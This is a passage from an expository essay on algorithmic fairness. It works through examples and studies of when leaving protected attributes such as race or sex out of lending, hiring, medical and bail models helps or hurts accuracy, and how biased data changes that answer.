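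The smaller group usually gets the worse predictions. Among applicants with the same features, if group 1's share is w and the two groups' true rates differ by Δ, the blind prediction misses group 1's true rate by (1 − w)Δ and group 0's by wΔ. If group 1 makes up a tenth of these applicants, the error is nine times as large for its members as for everyone else.

For yes-or-no decisions, a wrong probability matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose the lender wants to maximise accuracy and so approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. Approving an applicant is correct with probability p and refusing is correct with probability 1 − p. The aware lender picks whichever is more likely to be correct. Where the blind lender picks the other, its chance of being correct is lower by |2p − 1|. The loss of accuracy is therefore

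E[|2p(X, A) − 1| × D],

where D is 1 for people whose decision changes and 0 for everyone else. Equivalently, it is the average of |2p − 1| among the people whose decision changes, multiplied by their share of all applicants.

For example, the applicants might fall into four cells of equal size, by group and by whether their credit score is high or low.

| | True repayment rate | Aware decision (share correct) | Blind prediction | Blind decision (share correct) |
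|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high score | 80% | Approve (80%) | 80% | Approve (80%) |
| Group 1, high score | 80% | Approve (80%) | 80% | Approve (80%) |
| Group 0, low score | 30% | Refuse (70%) | 45% | Refuse (70%) |
| Group 1, low score | 60% | Approve (60%) | 45% | Refuse (40%) |
| Everyone | 62.5% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The blind model is correct for 67.5% of applicants and the aware model for 72.5%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, since the decision changes for a quarter of the applicants and |2 × 0.6 − 1| is 0.2. The whole loss falls on low scorers in group 1, most of whom would repay. The blind model rejects them all because it cannot distinguish them from low scorers in group 0.

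If the repayment rate of low scorers in group 1 is 45% instead of 60%, the blind prediction for low scorers falls to 37.5%. Both models refuse every low scorer and are correct for 71.25% of applicants, so removing the attribute does not reduce accuracy. The blind model's probabilities are still wrong by 7.5 percentage points for the low scorers in each group. That would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk, or to one with a threshold of 40%, which would want to approve low scorers in group 1.

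The loss can also come from decisions about group 0. If the 60% rate is restored but group 1 now makes up three-quarters of the low scorers, the blind prediction for low scorers rises to 52.5%, so the lender approves them all. It again loses 5 points of accuracy, now because it lends to low scorers in group 0, 70% of whom default. Whether the blind rule harms those borrowers depends on whether a loan they can't repay is worse for them than no loan.

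A similar formula gives the cost in profit. If a lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses L on a default, its threshold is t = L/(g + L), and each changed decision costs it (g + L)|p − t|. In the example at the start, a default cost twice what a repaid loan earns, and the blind model turned away 500 low-income women. Of these, 340 would have repaid and 160 would have defaulted, so lending to them would have earned the lender a net profit equal to that from 340 − 2 × 160 = 20 repaid loans. The high-income applicants bring in the equivalent of 840. The blind rule thus costs this lender about 2% of its profit, which it might not notice, while 340 women who would have repaid go without a loan.

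### Whether a preference for equality changes the choice

The aware model in the four-cell example approves everyone in group 1 and half of group 0, while the blind model approves half of each. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that even someone willing to give up 5 points of accuracy for equal approval rates should want the aware predictor. Their theorem concerns a planner, such as a college admissions office, who cares about both how well the admitted students do and how many of them come from a disadvantaged group.

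Suppose the planner has already decided how many students to admit from each group. The best choice is then the students in each group who are most likely to succeed, and finding them requires the most accurate predictions available, which use group membership. This holds for any split of places between the groups, including the one the planner prefers. A planner with a stronger preference for equality would go further down one group's list, which amounts to a lower threshold for that group, but would still have no reason to make the predictions less accurate.

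The paper's evidence comes from a national survey that followed American students who entered eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) reports the details. The sample contained 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college. The researchers predicted who would have a college grade average below 2.75 and simulated a college that admitted half of the students. They compared a blind model, an aware model and a model built on high-school data adjusted to give black and white students the same averages. For each model, they ranked black and white students separately and varied how far down each list the college went. When they held the share of admitted students with low college grades at 14%, black students made up 7% of the class with the blind model, 11% with the adjusted data and 19% with the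 aware model.

The aware model did better because high-school records predicted college grades differently for black and white students. The blind model put some black students in the second-riskiest tenth when the aware model put them in the safest tenth, so it rejected some strong black applicants and admitted weaker black applicants instead. If race had only shifted every black student's chance by the same amount, the order within each list would have stayed the same, and using separate lists would have been enough to account for the difference. The result therefore depends on a pattern that may not appear in other data. The sample of black students was also small, and everyone in it had already got into a college.

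The theorem also holds only if the planner can set a different threshold for each group. With a single threshold of 50%, the aware predictor in the four-cell example gives group 1 twice the approval rate of group 0. If group 0 is the disadvantaged group and the law forbids separate thresholds, a planner who cares enough about equal approval could reasonably prefer the blind predictor. American colleges can no longer use race in either the prediction or the threshold.

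In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to a planner who gives more weight to good outcomes in one group than in the other. The result holds even when the recorded outcome differs from the one the planner cares about, provided the planner believes the two are related and corrects the predictions accordingly. It also assumes that people agree on which outcome matters, which the authors concede is often untrue. For example, a court deciding whether to release defendants before trial may have aims beyond preventing misconduct.

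### Accurate risks and a common threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a related argument for cases where nobody would want separate thresholds. Take a medical test that brings a net benefit v(1) to a patient who has the disease and v(0) to one who doesn't, where v(0) is negative because the test costs time and discomfort. For a patient whose risk of disease is r, the expected benefit is r × v(1) + (1 − r) × v(0). This is positive when

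r > v(0) / (v(0) − v(1)).

The formula does not include the patient's group, so if the test is equally burdensome and equally helpful for men and women, both should have the same threshold. Given what the doctor knows, testing everyone above it makes the better choice for each patient, and so produces the largest total benefit. Any policy that departs from this threshold, for example to equalise selection rates, must test some people who would be better off without the test or miss some who need it.

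A common threshold holds people to the same standard only if the risk estimates are accurate. In the four-cell example, the blind lender sets a 50% threshold for everyone but refuses people in group 1 whose true chance of repaying is 60%, so those people in effect face a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point about tools that judges use to decide whom to detain. Women reoffend less often than men with the same score, so judges who rely on a tool that ignores sex hold women to a stricter standard.

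Their formal result is that no blind policy maximises total benefit if three conditions hold. First, the threshold must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Second, some people must have aware risk estimates close to the threshold, both above and below, and some must have blind estimates close to it. Third, among people with the same blind estimate, the aware estimates must differ by more than some minimum amount. When the 60% in the table became 45%, the loss disappeared because the second condition failed, and nobody was close enough to the threshold for the correction to matter. That can easily happen with four cells, but a model with many features spreads people across the whole range of risks, so some will nearly always be close to the threshold.

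The result doesn't show how large the loss is, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the loss is sometimes smaller than expected. They also describe drawbacks to using the attribute, which the formula leaves out. Doctors and the public may take a race-specific risk score as evidence of innate differences between races, and defendants may lose trust in a court that uses sex to estimate their risk.

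The argument for a common threshold rests on the assumptions that people agree on what the decision is worth, that one person's decision does not affect others, and that there are enough tests for everyone above the threshold. These assumptions fit many medical decisions fairly well. They fit lending less well, because the threshold reflects the lender's costs, and an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying may want the loan just as much as one with a 55% chance. A more accurate prediction is sure to help the lender but helps only some applicants.

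Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated college admissions with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The members of the imagined admissions committee all wanted both well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but weighed these aims differently. For each of five formal fairness rules, every policy the rule allowed was worse on both aims than some policy that broke it.

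Two of the five rules, including the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, are related to blindness but stricter, because they also try to remove the indirect effects of race, such as its effect on test scores through schooling. In the simulation, the college could satisfy either rule only by admitting everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. For the applicants with the highest chance of admission, the rule requires that chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been had they belonged to the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If a change of race could have led to any test score, that average covers every applicant in the other group, so they all have the maximum chance, and by the same reasoning so does everyone else. The conclusion fails if race shifts every score by exactly the same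 amount, but that is hardly realistic. The example shows that the loss of accuracy can grow quickly as a rule tries to remove more of the indirect effects of race.

### Small samples and simple models

Real lenders have to estimate p and q from past borrowers, and with few borrowers, leaving out the attribute can improve the predictions. Suppose that the lender has n past borrowers with a certain score, half from each group, and that about half of them repaid. If it estimates each group's repayment rate separately, chance adds about 0.5/n to its average squared error. If it pools the groups, chance adds only about 0.25/n, because the estimate rests on twice as many people, but ignoring the difference between the groups adds Δ²/4. Pooling is therefore better as long as

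n < 1/Δ².

If 45% of one group and 55% of the other repay, the lender needs about 100 borrowers with that score before separate estimates are more accurate. If the rates are 49% and 51%, it needs about 2,500. A model with many features has few people at each combination of them, so adding the attribute can easily reduce accuracy unless something limits how freely the model uses it.

Simple models bring a different problem. The ideal aware rule makes the best decision for every combination of features and group, so it leaves no group worse off in accuracy. A model that can use the attribute only in a restricted way has to make compromises. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 101 people. The 25 young men and 25 old women all have the condition that the model should detect, while the 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A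 model without age or sex predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 mistakes. The aware model adds a fixed number of points for being young and a fixed number for being female, which forces the scores to satisfy

young woman = young man + old woman − old man.

To classify the other three groups correctly, the model must give young men and old women positive scores and old men a negative one. The score for young women is then positive too. The total falls to 24 mistakes, but all of them are on young women, whom the blind model always classified correctly. A separate term for each of the four combinations would remove every mistake.

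With real patients, too, adding protected attributes can lower a model's overall error rate while raising it for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues fitted models to detect sleep apnea in 1,152 people. Adding sex and age group lowered the error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30 it fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The data included only 49 men under 30, so the increase for that group amounts to one or two patients.

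Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using a group attribute. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without the attribute, and at least as accurate as the ones it would get by claiming to belong to another group. If a model fails either condition for a group, patients in that group would get more accurate predictions by withholding the attribute or lying about it. The researchers tested six clinical datasets using logistic regression, a standard method that adds up points for each feature, with separate terms for attributes such as age and sex. In four of the six, the model's error rate for at least one group violated a condition by a statistically significant margin. They used a lenient 10% significance level and tested several groups in each dataset, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

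They also tried to predict which of 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury would die. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate on new patients by 1.4 points, to 27.1%, but the error rate rose by 2.7 points for black men and by 1.9 for men recorded as neither black nor white. Using the blind model's predictions for these two groups would undo the harm. A model trained only on black men would cut their error rate further, to 15.6 points below that of the aware model. Both remedies require the hospital to know the patient's race, so neither satisfies the blind rule. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should include race only where there is evidence that it improves the predictions, but that hospitals should collect it anyway to check whether it does.

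Such evidence can require a lot of data. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a sample size that guarantees, at a chosen level of confidence, that a group's gain in the training data will carry over to new people. This number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people. For a fairly simple model (complexity 10 on the formula's scale), confirming a gain of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 170,000 members of the group. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a much smaller test sample will often be enough to tell whether the gain is real, but the six groups in the sleep apnea data had only 48 to 447 members.

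Small samples also affect blind models. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a lender that must use one formula for everyone but may use the attribute in training, which is the weakest version of the rule. The lender wants to minimise

λ × (error in the red group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the blue group).

If 90% of applicants are in the red group, setting λ to 0.9 gives every applicant equal weight, and setting it to 0.5 gives the two groups equal weight. Fallah and colleagues prove for linear models that limited data can disturb this balance. Even if the overall loss rises only slightly, one group's error may increase while the other's falls, so the lender unintentionally favours one group.

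Part of the disturbance comes from chance in who repaid. The rest arises when the lender also has to estimate how applicants' characteristics are distributed, and it grows as the true formulas for the two groups diverge. When the formulas differ a lot, Fallah and colleagues advise the lender to collect repayment data on similar numbers of people from each group, even if the lender gives one group more weight.

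### When someone else chooses the model

The proof that more information cannot hurt assumes that the person who receives it wants to use it well. Rambachan and colleagues also consider a regulator who faces many firms, some of them prejudiced. When people make the hiring decisions, each additional characteristic the regulator allows helps unprejudiced firms predict productivity but gives prejudiced firms another way to screen out applicants. The regulator cannot tell which firms are prejudiced or which characteristics matter for the job. In this model, the best policy closely resembles existing law, with a ban on direct use of the protected attribute and a test for disparate impact.

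If the firms use algorithms and disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics predict productivity. It can then allow all of them and still make prejudiced firms hire like other firms. But the model assumes that people with the same characteristics are equally productive on average in both groups. Race or sex therefore adds little to the predictions of an algorithm that already uses all of those characteristics, so the result supports letting algorithms use many other features more than it supports letting them use protected attributes.

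*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) allows the groups to differ. In its model, a policymaker decides what information an algorithm may use, and can ban an input or blur it, for example by adding noise. A second party, such as a hospital, then builds the most accurate algorithm it can. The policymaker wants a low error rate in each group and a small difference between those rates, and may weigh these aims in different ways.

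Liang and colleagues prove that banning the attribute makes every such policymaker worse off if and only if the permitted features are "group-balanced". A group's best rule is the one based on those features that gives the group its lowest error rate. The features are group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule, and "group-skewed" if not.

The four-cell example is group-balanced. Group 0's best rule is to approve only high scorers, which gives error rates of 25% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. Group 1's best rule is to approve everybody, which gives 45% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. Without the attribute, a policymaker who insists on equal error rates can do no better than 35% for both groups, by approving half the low scorers at random. With the attribute, that policymaker can get 30% for both, and a policymaker who cares more about accuracy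 can get 25% for group 0 and 30% for group 1.

With the 45% repayment rate, the example is group-skewed. Approving only high scorers is now the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 25% for group 0 and 32.5% for group 1. A policymaker who cares only about accuracy loses nothing from a ban, since a model that uses the attribute makes the same decisions. A policymaker who insists on equal error rates could have 32.5% for both groups with the attribute but must accept 35% without it, which is worse for both groups. Skewed features are likely when the data mean the same thing for both groups but are more accurate for one, as when hospitals keep better records on richer patients.

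*Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, adds that worsening predictions for both groups for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the features are group-skewed. Under the same theory, a policymaker who can use group identity should never completely exclude another feature that matters for the decision, such as a test score in college admissions, but excluding test scores can be the best choice for some policymakers who are barred from using group identity. A ban on using race may therefore give a college that cares about equality a reason to discard other useful information.

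Balance and skew can both occur in practice. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets. One was group-skewed, and the other was on the borderline, with the two groups' error rates equal under each group's best rule. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether excluding an input is optimal, which a regulator could apply to a particular model.

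## How biased data changes the cost

The proof that withholding an attribute can never raise the best achievable accuracy assumes that the data are correct. Records are often wrong, and the errors can affect one group more than another. With feature bias, an input is less accurate for one group or means something different for it. With label bias, the recorded outcome differs from the true outcome more for one group. With selection bias, the data include outcomes only for people who were selected, such as applicants who got a loan, and the selection differed between groups. A model that uses the attribute can correct for feature bias but tends to reproduce label bias. Leaving out race may therefore harm patients whose medical histories are incomplete, but help job applicants if supervisors rated people like them unfairly in the past.

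### Features that are less reliable for one group

A lender might judge job stability by the number of days an applicant worked in the past three years. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that this measure disadvantages women who took maternity leave. A blind model must count a six-month gap equally against men and women. An aware model can learn that gaps predict default less well among women, and give women's gaps less weight. It still cannot distinguish a woman who took leave from one who lost her job, so its correction is right only on average.

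Medical histories have the same problem. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a close relative who had a certain cancer, which raises their own ten-year risk from 1% to 3%. Doctors record all of these family histories in group 0 but only half of them in group 1. One in nine people in group 1 with no recorded history then has an unrecorded one, which raises the average risk for those with no recorded history to about 1.2%, compared with 1% in group 0. A blind model predicts the same risk for people with no recorded history in both groups, which is too low for group 1 and too high for group 0.

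In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this problem among 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of whom had joined a research cohort through community health centres in the southeastern United States. About 69% were black and the rest white. Among black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of colorectal cancer, against 8.4% of white participants, and a larger share said they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

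The researchers fitted two models that used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The blind model left out race, while the aware model included it and allowed family history to have a different weight for black participants. In the blind model, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the aware model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by only 1.02 for black participants. Among people who reported no family history, the aware model gave black participants 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants.

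Knowing race hardly improved the ranking of patients. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who developed the disease than to a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On held-out test data, the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among black participants. Race mattered much more for the level of predicted risk. The blind model underestimated risk for black participants and overestimated it for white ones. When Zink and colleagues flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged were black with the blind model and 74.4% with the aware model. A clinic that used the blind model to decide whom to screen would therefore have offered fewer tests to black participants, the group with more cancer, than one that used the aware model.

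Missing family histories can explain only a small part of this shift. If such histories were really as common among black participants as among white ones, about 2.7% of the black participants who reported none would have had one. At 1.8 times the usual odds, those people would raise the average for their group by about 2%, far less than the 38% in the aware model. Zink and colleagues say that the higher odds probably also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment, although their results held when they added income, education and insurance to the models. The aware model corrects for the combined effect of all these causes without separating them, and can do so even when nobody knows what they are.

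Health records often differ by race in how complete, correct and up to date they are, according to a review, *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025). Better measurement can reduce the need for race as an input. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that, in one set of lung data, the more body measurements the models used, the less adding race improved their predictions for black people.

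### Outcomes that understate one group's success

An aware model corrects for feature bias by comparing the features with the outcome. If the recorded outcome is itself biased, the same comparison produces wrong predictions. Suppose an employer gives applicants a test and trains a model on supervisors' ratings of past employees. The low scorers are split equally between two groups, and 70% of them in each group do the job well. Supervisors rate group 0 correctly but mark three in seven good workers in group 1 as failures, so the records show a 40% success rate for that group. The employer hires anyone whose predicted chance of success is above 50%.

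| | True success rate | Recorded success rate | Aware model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, low score | 70% | 70% | Hire | Hire |
| Group 1, low score | 70% | 40% | Refuse | Hire |
| Decisions that match the records | | | 65% | 55% |
| Decisions that match the truth | | | 50% | 70% |

The blind model predicts 55% for everyone, so the employer hires both groups. It is 10 points less accurate than the aware model when judged by the records, but it is actually 20 points more accurate. An employer that tested both models on its own records would therefore choose the worse one. Testing them on more employees would not help if the same supervisors supplied the ratings.

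Blindness dilutes the supervisors' bias but doesn't remove it. The blind prediction of 55% is still 15 points too low, and it is now too low for group 0 as well. If group 1 made up 80% of the low scorers, the blind prediction would fall to 46% and the employer would refuse everybody. Only 30% of its decisions would be correct, compared with 38% under the aware model, which would still hire group 0.

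Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general result about when to leave out a feature. Write Y for the true outcome, X for the other features and F for the prediction of the recorded outcome by a model that uses every feature. Leaving one feature out improves predictions of the truth if, among people with the same X, F and Y are uncorrelated or move in opposite directions, as long as the feature changes some predictions. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The terms in their proof show that including the feature changes the squared error by

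E[Var(F | X)] − 2E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

With accurate labels, the covariance equals the variance, so including the feature reduces the error by exactly the amount the basic loss formula gives. With biased labels, the covariance can be smaller. For two groups with the same permitted features, the expression becomes w(1 − w)D′(D′ − 2D), where w is one group's share, D′ is the recorded gap between their success rates and D is the true gap. Leaving out the attribute improves the predictions whenever the true gap is less than half the recorded one, or runs in the opposite direction. The recorded gap in the employer's data is 30 points, so the blind model predicts better if the true gap is below 15.

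The true gap in offending can easily run opposite to the gap in arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and so may be less likely to reoffend. But police are more likely to catch them if they do, so a model trained on arrests gives them a higher risk score. Using the neighbourhood as an input therefore improves predictions of arrests but worsens predictions of crime.

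Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also compared a recorded proxy, medical spending, with a measure closer to patients' actual health. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their spending, but black patients tend to have lower costs than equally sick white patients. The researchers trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic version of real patient records. One used 150 features, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more of those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more black patients. The researchers removed past spending together with race, so the comparison does not show how much either omission contributed.

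An employer that knew how often supervisors misjudged group 1 could do better than both the aware and the blind model. Supervisors record four-sevenths of that group's successes, so dividing the recorded rate of 40% by four-sevenths gives the true rate of 70%. *How to be fair* (2024) proves that if label bias depends only on group membership, the recorded rate is a linear function of the true rate within each group. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the order within each group stays the same, so the college planner of Kleinberg and colleagues, who ranks each group separately, would choose the same people as with accurate labels. Correcting the rates and ranking groups separately both require knowing who belongs to which group.

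A blind model also loses its advantage if its features reveal the group. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which range from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by an average of b points each. Their models did not receive gender, but did receive embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the text of essays, letters and résumés. Another model could predict gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%.

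The bias passed almost entirely into the predictions. For a model that predicts the biased scores perfectly from the embeddings, Isley and colleagues derive the average difference between male and female versions of the same application as

bias with accurate labels + 2b × (change in the predicted probability of being male).

Switching names, pronouns and similar cues changed the predicted probability of being male by 0.91, so each point of b added about 1.8 points to the difference. When b reached 2.5, selecting the top fifth of applicants by predicted score admitted almost no women, and the average true score of the admitted class fell.

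Isley and colleagues got better results by limiting what the model could learn. They used a language model to score each application on 396 criteria that admissions officers considered relevant. Gender was much harder to infer from these scores (an AUC of 61.7%). The models that used embeddings were more accurate on the biased labels, but the model that used only the 396 criteria was more accurate on the original scores, which is consistent with the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. The bias in this experiment was artificial, and the method depends on experts being able to list what matters. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also found, across several datasets, that label bias did more damage to fairness where the features predicted the protected attribute well. In two datasets with weak proxies, it had no significant effect, even at the maximum level of bias.

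### Outcomes seen only for the people someone chose

An employer has performance records only for the people it hired. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, show that a model trained on such data can favour the group that suffered discrimination instead of inheriting the prejudice against it.

Suppose half the low scorers in each group interview well. They succeed 80% of the time and the rest 40%, so the average is 60% in both groups. Nobody records how the interviews went. A prejudiced manager hires every low scorer in group 0 but only those who interviewed well in group 1. The employer's records show success rates of 60% for group 0 and 80% for group 1. An aware model trained on these records will rank low scorers from group 1 above those from group 0, because the manager hired only the stronger ones from group 1.

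The theorem extends this reasoning to any number of features. If p is the true average for a group with given features, and u is the amount by which someone's interview raises or lowers their own chance, then a manager who requires a chance of at least t produces a recorded success rate of

p + E[u | u ≥ t − p].

Raising t can only raise this average. The model therefore becomes more favourable towards the group as the manager becomes more prejudiced, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. This happens only if the manager acts on information missing from the data and the records measure success without bias. It also depends on what the employer trains the model to predict.

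| What the model learns to predict | Aware, group 0 | Aware, group 1 | Blind, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| The manager's decision to hire | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Success, counting everyone refused as a failure | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| True success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the employer trains the model to imitate the manager, or counts rejected applicants as failures, the labels are biased. The aware model then reproduces the manager's prejudice, and blindness protects group 1. If the employer instead trains the model on the success of the people it hired, blindness removes an advantage from group 1, the group that suffered discrimination. That advantage is still an error, because the aware model overestimates group 1 by 20 points, while the blind model overestimates both groups by 7.

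With more features, the effect of blindness is less predictable. Rambachan and Roth note that bias reversal still occurs under blindness if the features fully reveal race. If the features reveal race only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction as the decision-maker becomes more prejudiced.

The researchers tested the theory on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York between 2008 and 2013. In policing, prejudice means searching black pedestrians on weaker evidence, which lowers the share of searches that find anything. The researchers simulated more prejudiced officers by deleting some searches, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models placed more black pedestrians in that half when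 they were trained to predict the search itself or to count unsearched people as carrying nothing.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) tried to correct for selection directly in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. New York bail judges released 72% of the defendants in their data, and only released defendants can miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. The city's courts assign judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release more than 85% of defendants. The researchers compared misconduct rates across judges and extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone, to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. The estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient real judges.

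A conventional model that did not use race and was trained only on released defendants gave black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for this selection reduced the squared error by about 12.5% but left most of the gap. Arnold and colleagues then subtracted from each feature, such as prior convictions, the average difference between black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This removed the gap, and the squared error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing than rearrests do. But the adjustment uses each defendant's race, so the model breaks the blind rule, and the researchers warn that courts might treat it as disparate treatment.

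Selection also makes it harder to judge whether a company could have used a fairer model, which plaintiffs must show in the last stage of a disparate-impact case. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for this situation. It defines a less discriminatory alternative as a model that is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects.

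### Constraints on results as a correction

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness rule can lead to the most accurate model when the data are biased. Engineers usually expect such a rule to reduce accuracy, since it limits the models they can choose. Blum and Stangl assume that the records are accurate for an advantaged group, A, but that some successes in a disadvantaged group, B, are missing from the data and others appear as failures. A program that only minimises errors on these data may learn to refuse everyone in B. The remedy is the looser rule of Hardt and colleagues, often called equal opportunity, which requires the model to approve the same share of recorded successes in each group.

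The employer's biased ratings show why this works. Hiring low scorers from both groups satisfies the rule because it accepts every recorded success in each group. Refusing only group 1 breaks it. Refusing everybody would also comply, but it would match only 45% of the records, while hiring everybody matches 55%. The rule therefore leads the employer to hire everybody, which is the best decision given the true outcomes. More generally, if errors affect B's successes at random, the best model approves the same share of B's recorded successes as of B's true successes. Under the rule, a model that treats B more harshly has to treat A just as harshly, which creates many mistakes in the accurate part of the data.

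The correction can fail if A is too small or outcomes are too hard to predict. Blum and Stangl show that it works however strong the bias is, if B is at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. If group 1 made up 80% of the employer's low scorers, refusing everybody would match more of the records than hiring everybody, and the rule would not help.

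Other fairness rules are less reliable. The strict form of equal error rates fails under label bias, because hiring good workers whom supervisors marked as failures counts as a mistake. Equal selection rates fail when successes are missing from the data. If half of each group deserves approval and half of B's successes are missing, a perfect model approves half of A's records but only a third of B's.

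None of this supports removing the attribute. Blum and Stangl assume that the best model may treat the two groups' features differently, so it has to know or infer who belongs to which group. They point out that if one model were best for both groups, engineers could learn it from group A's accurate records alone. The proof also assumes that the groups are equally likely to succeed. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model is itself fair and robust. Someone who believes that a recorded gap reflects a real difference would reject that condition.

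This disagreement matters most for crime. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) apply constraints on results to the COMPAS data. They argue that critics who use rearrests to calculate the loss of accuracy are relying on a biased measure, since reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. This is a good reason to doubt the usual estimates of the loss, but the same lack of data makes it hard to establish that the constraints don't reduce accuracy.

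### Working out which bias is present

An analyst may know only that, among past employees with low test scores, 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 succeeded. The gap may reflect a real difference in training, or the test may underrate group 0. Supervisors may have rated group 1 unfairly low, or the manager may have demanded better interviews from group 0 when hiring. All four explanations fit the records equally well. An aware model would predict the success of new applicants correctly under the first two explanations and wrongly under the last two.

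Amazon's well-known hiring tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and most commentators blamed prejudice in past hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have lacked some relevant feature that differed between men and women, and used signs of gender as a substitute. This could happen even with accurate labels. Their own embedding models favoured women by 0.64 points before the researchers added any bias to the scores. Models with fuller information showed almost no difference, so the officers' scores were probably not the cause.

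*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found that collecting more labels from a biased source can increase the bias. Engineers trying to help the group with the lowest recorded accuracy may then pick the wrong group.

An independent measure of the outcome is much more useful. Counting chronic diseases revealed the problem with medical spending, and phone location data have shown that police issue speeding tickets unevenly across neighbourhoods. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small sample, which may be enough to compare models even if it is not enough to train them. Zink and colleagues defined the outcome in several ways to check whether under-reported cancers could explain their results, and warn that adjusting for race may not help a model that predicts a biased label. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the weaker remedy of predicting arrests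 for violent crime, which researchers believe reflect true offending better than arrests for minor drug use do.

Where no better measure exists, analysts can only test a range of assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They simulated future crimes under different assumptions about how likely people arrested in heavily policed areas were to offend, compared with people arrested elsewhere who had the same age and number of past arrests. Leaving out location improved predictions if people in the heavily policed areas were less likely to offend, and worsened them if they were sufficiently more likely to. They could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

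Selection bias is easier to measure than label bias, at least for an organisation that can experiment. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that learning from selected outcomes requires making some decisions at random. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, though it would lose money on some defaults. A similar experiment would not reveal the label bias in arrest records, because even if judges released every defendant, a court would still learn only whom the police arrested.

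## How other features stand in for the attribute, and methods that limit this

A model that never receives a protected attribute can still use it indirectly, because training shifts the weights on permitted features that correlate with the attribute to make up for its absence. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Write y for the lender's profit on a loan in hundreds of dollars, x for the number of loans the applicant has repaid before, and a for the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Suppose that

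y = βx + γa + error,

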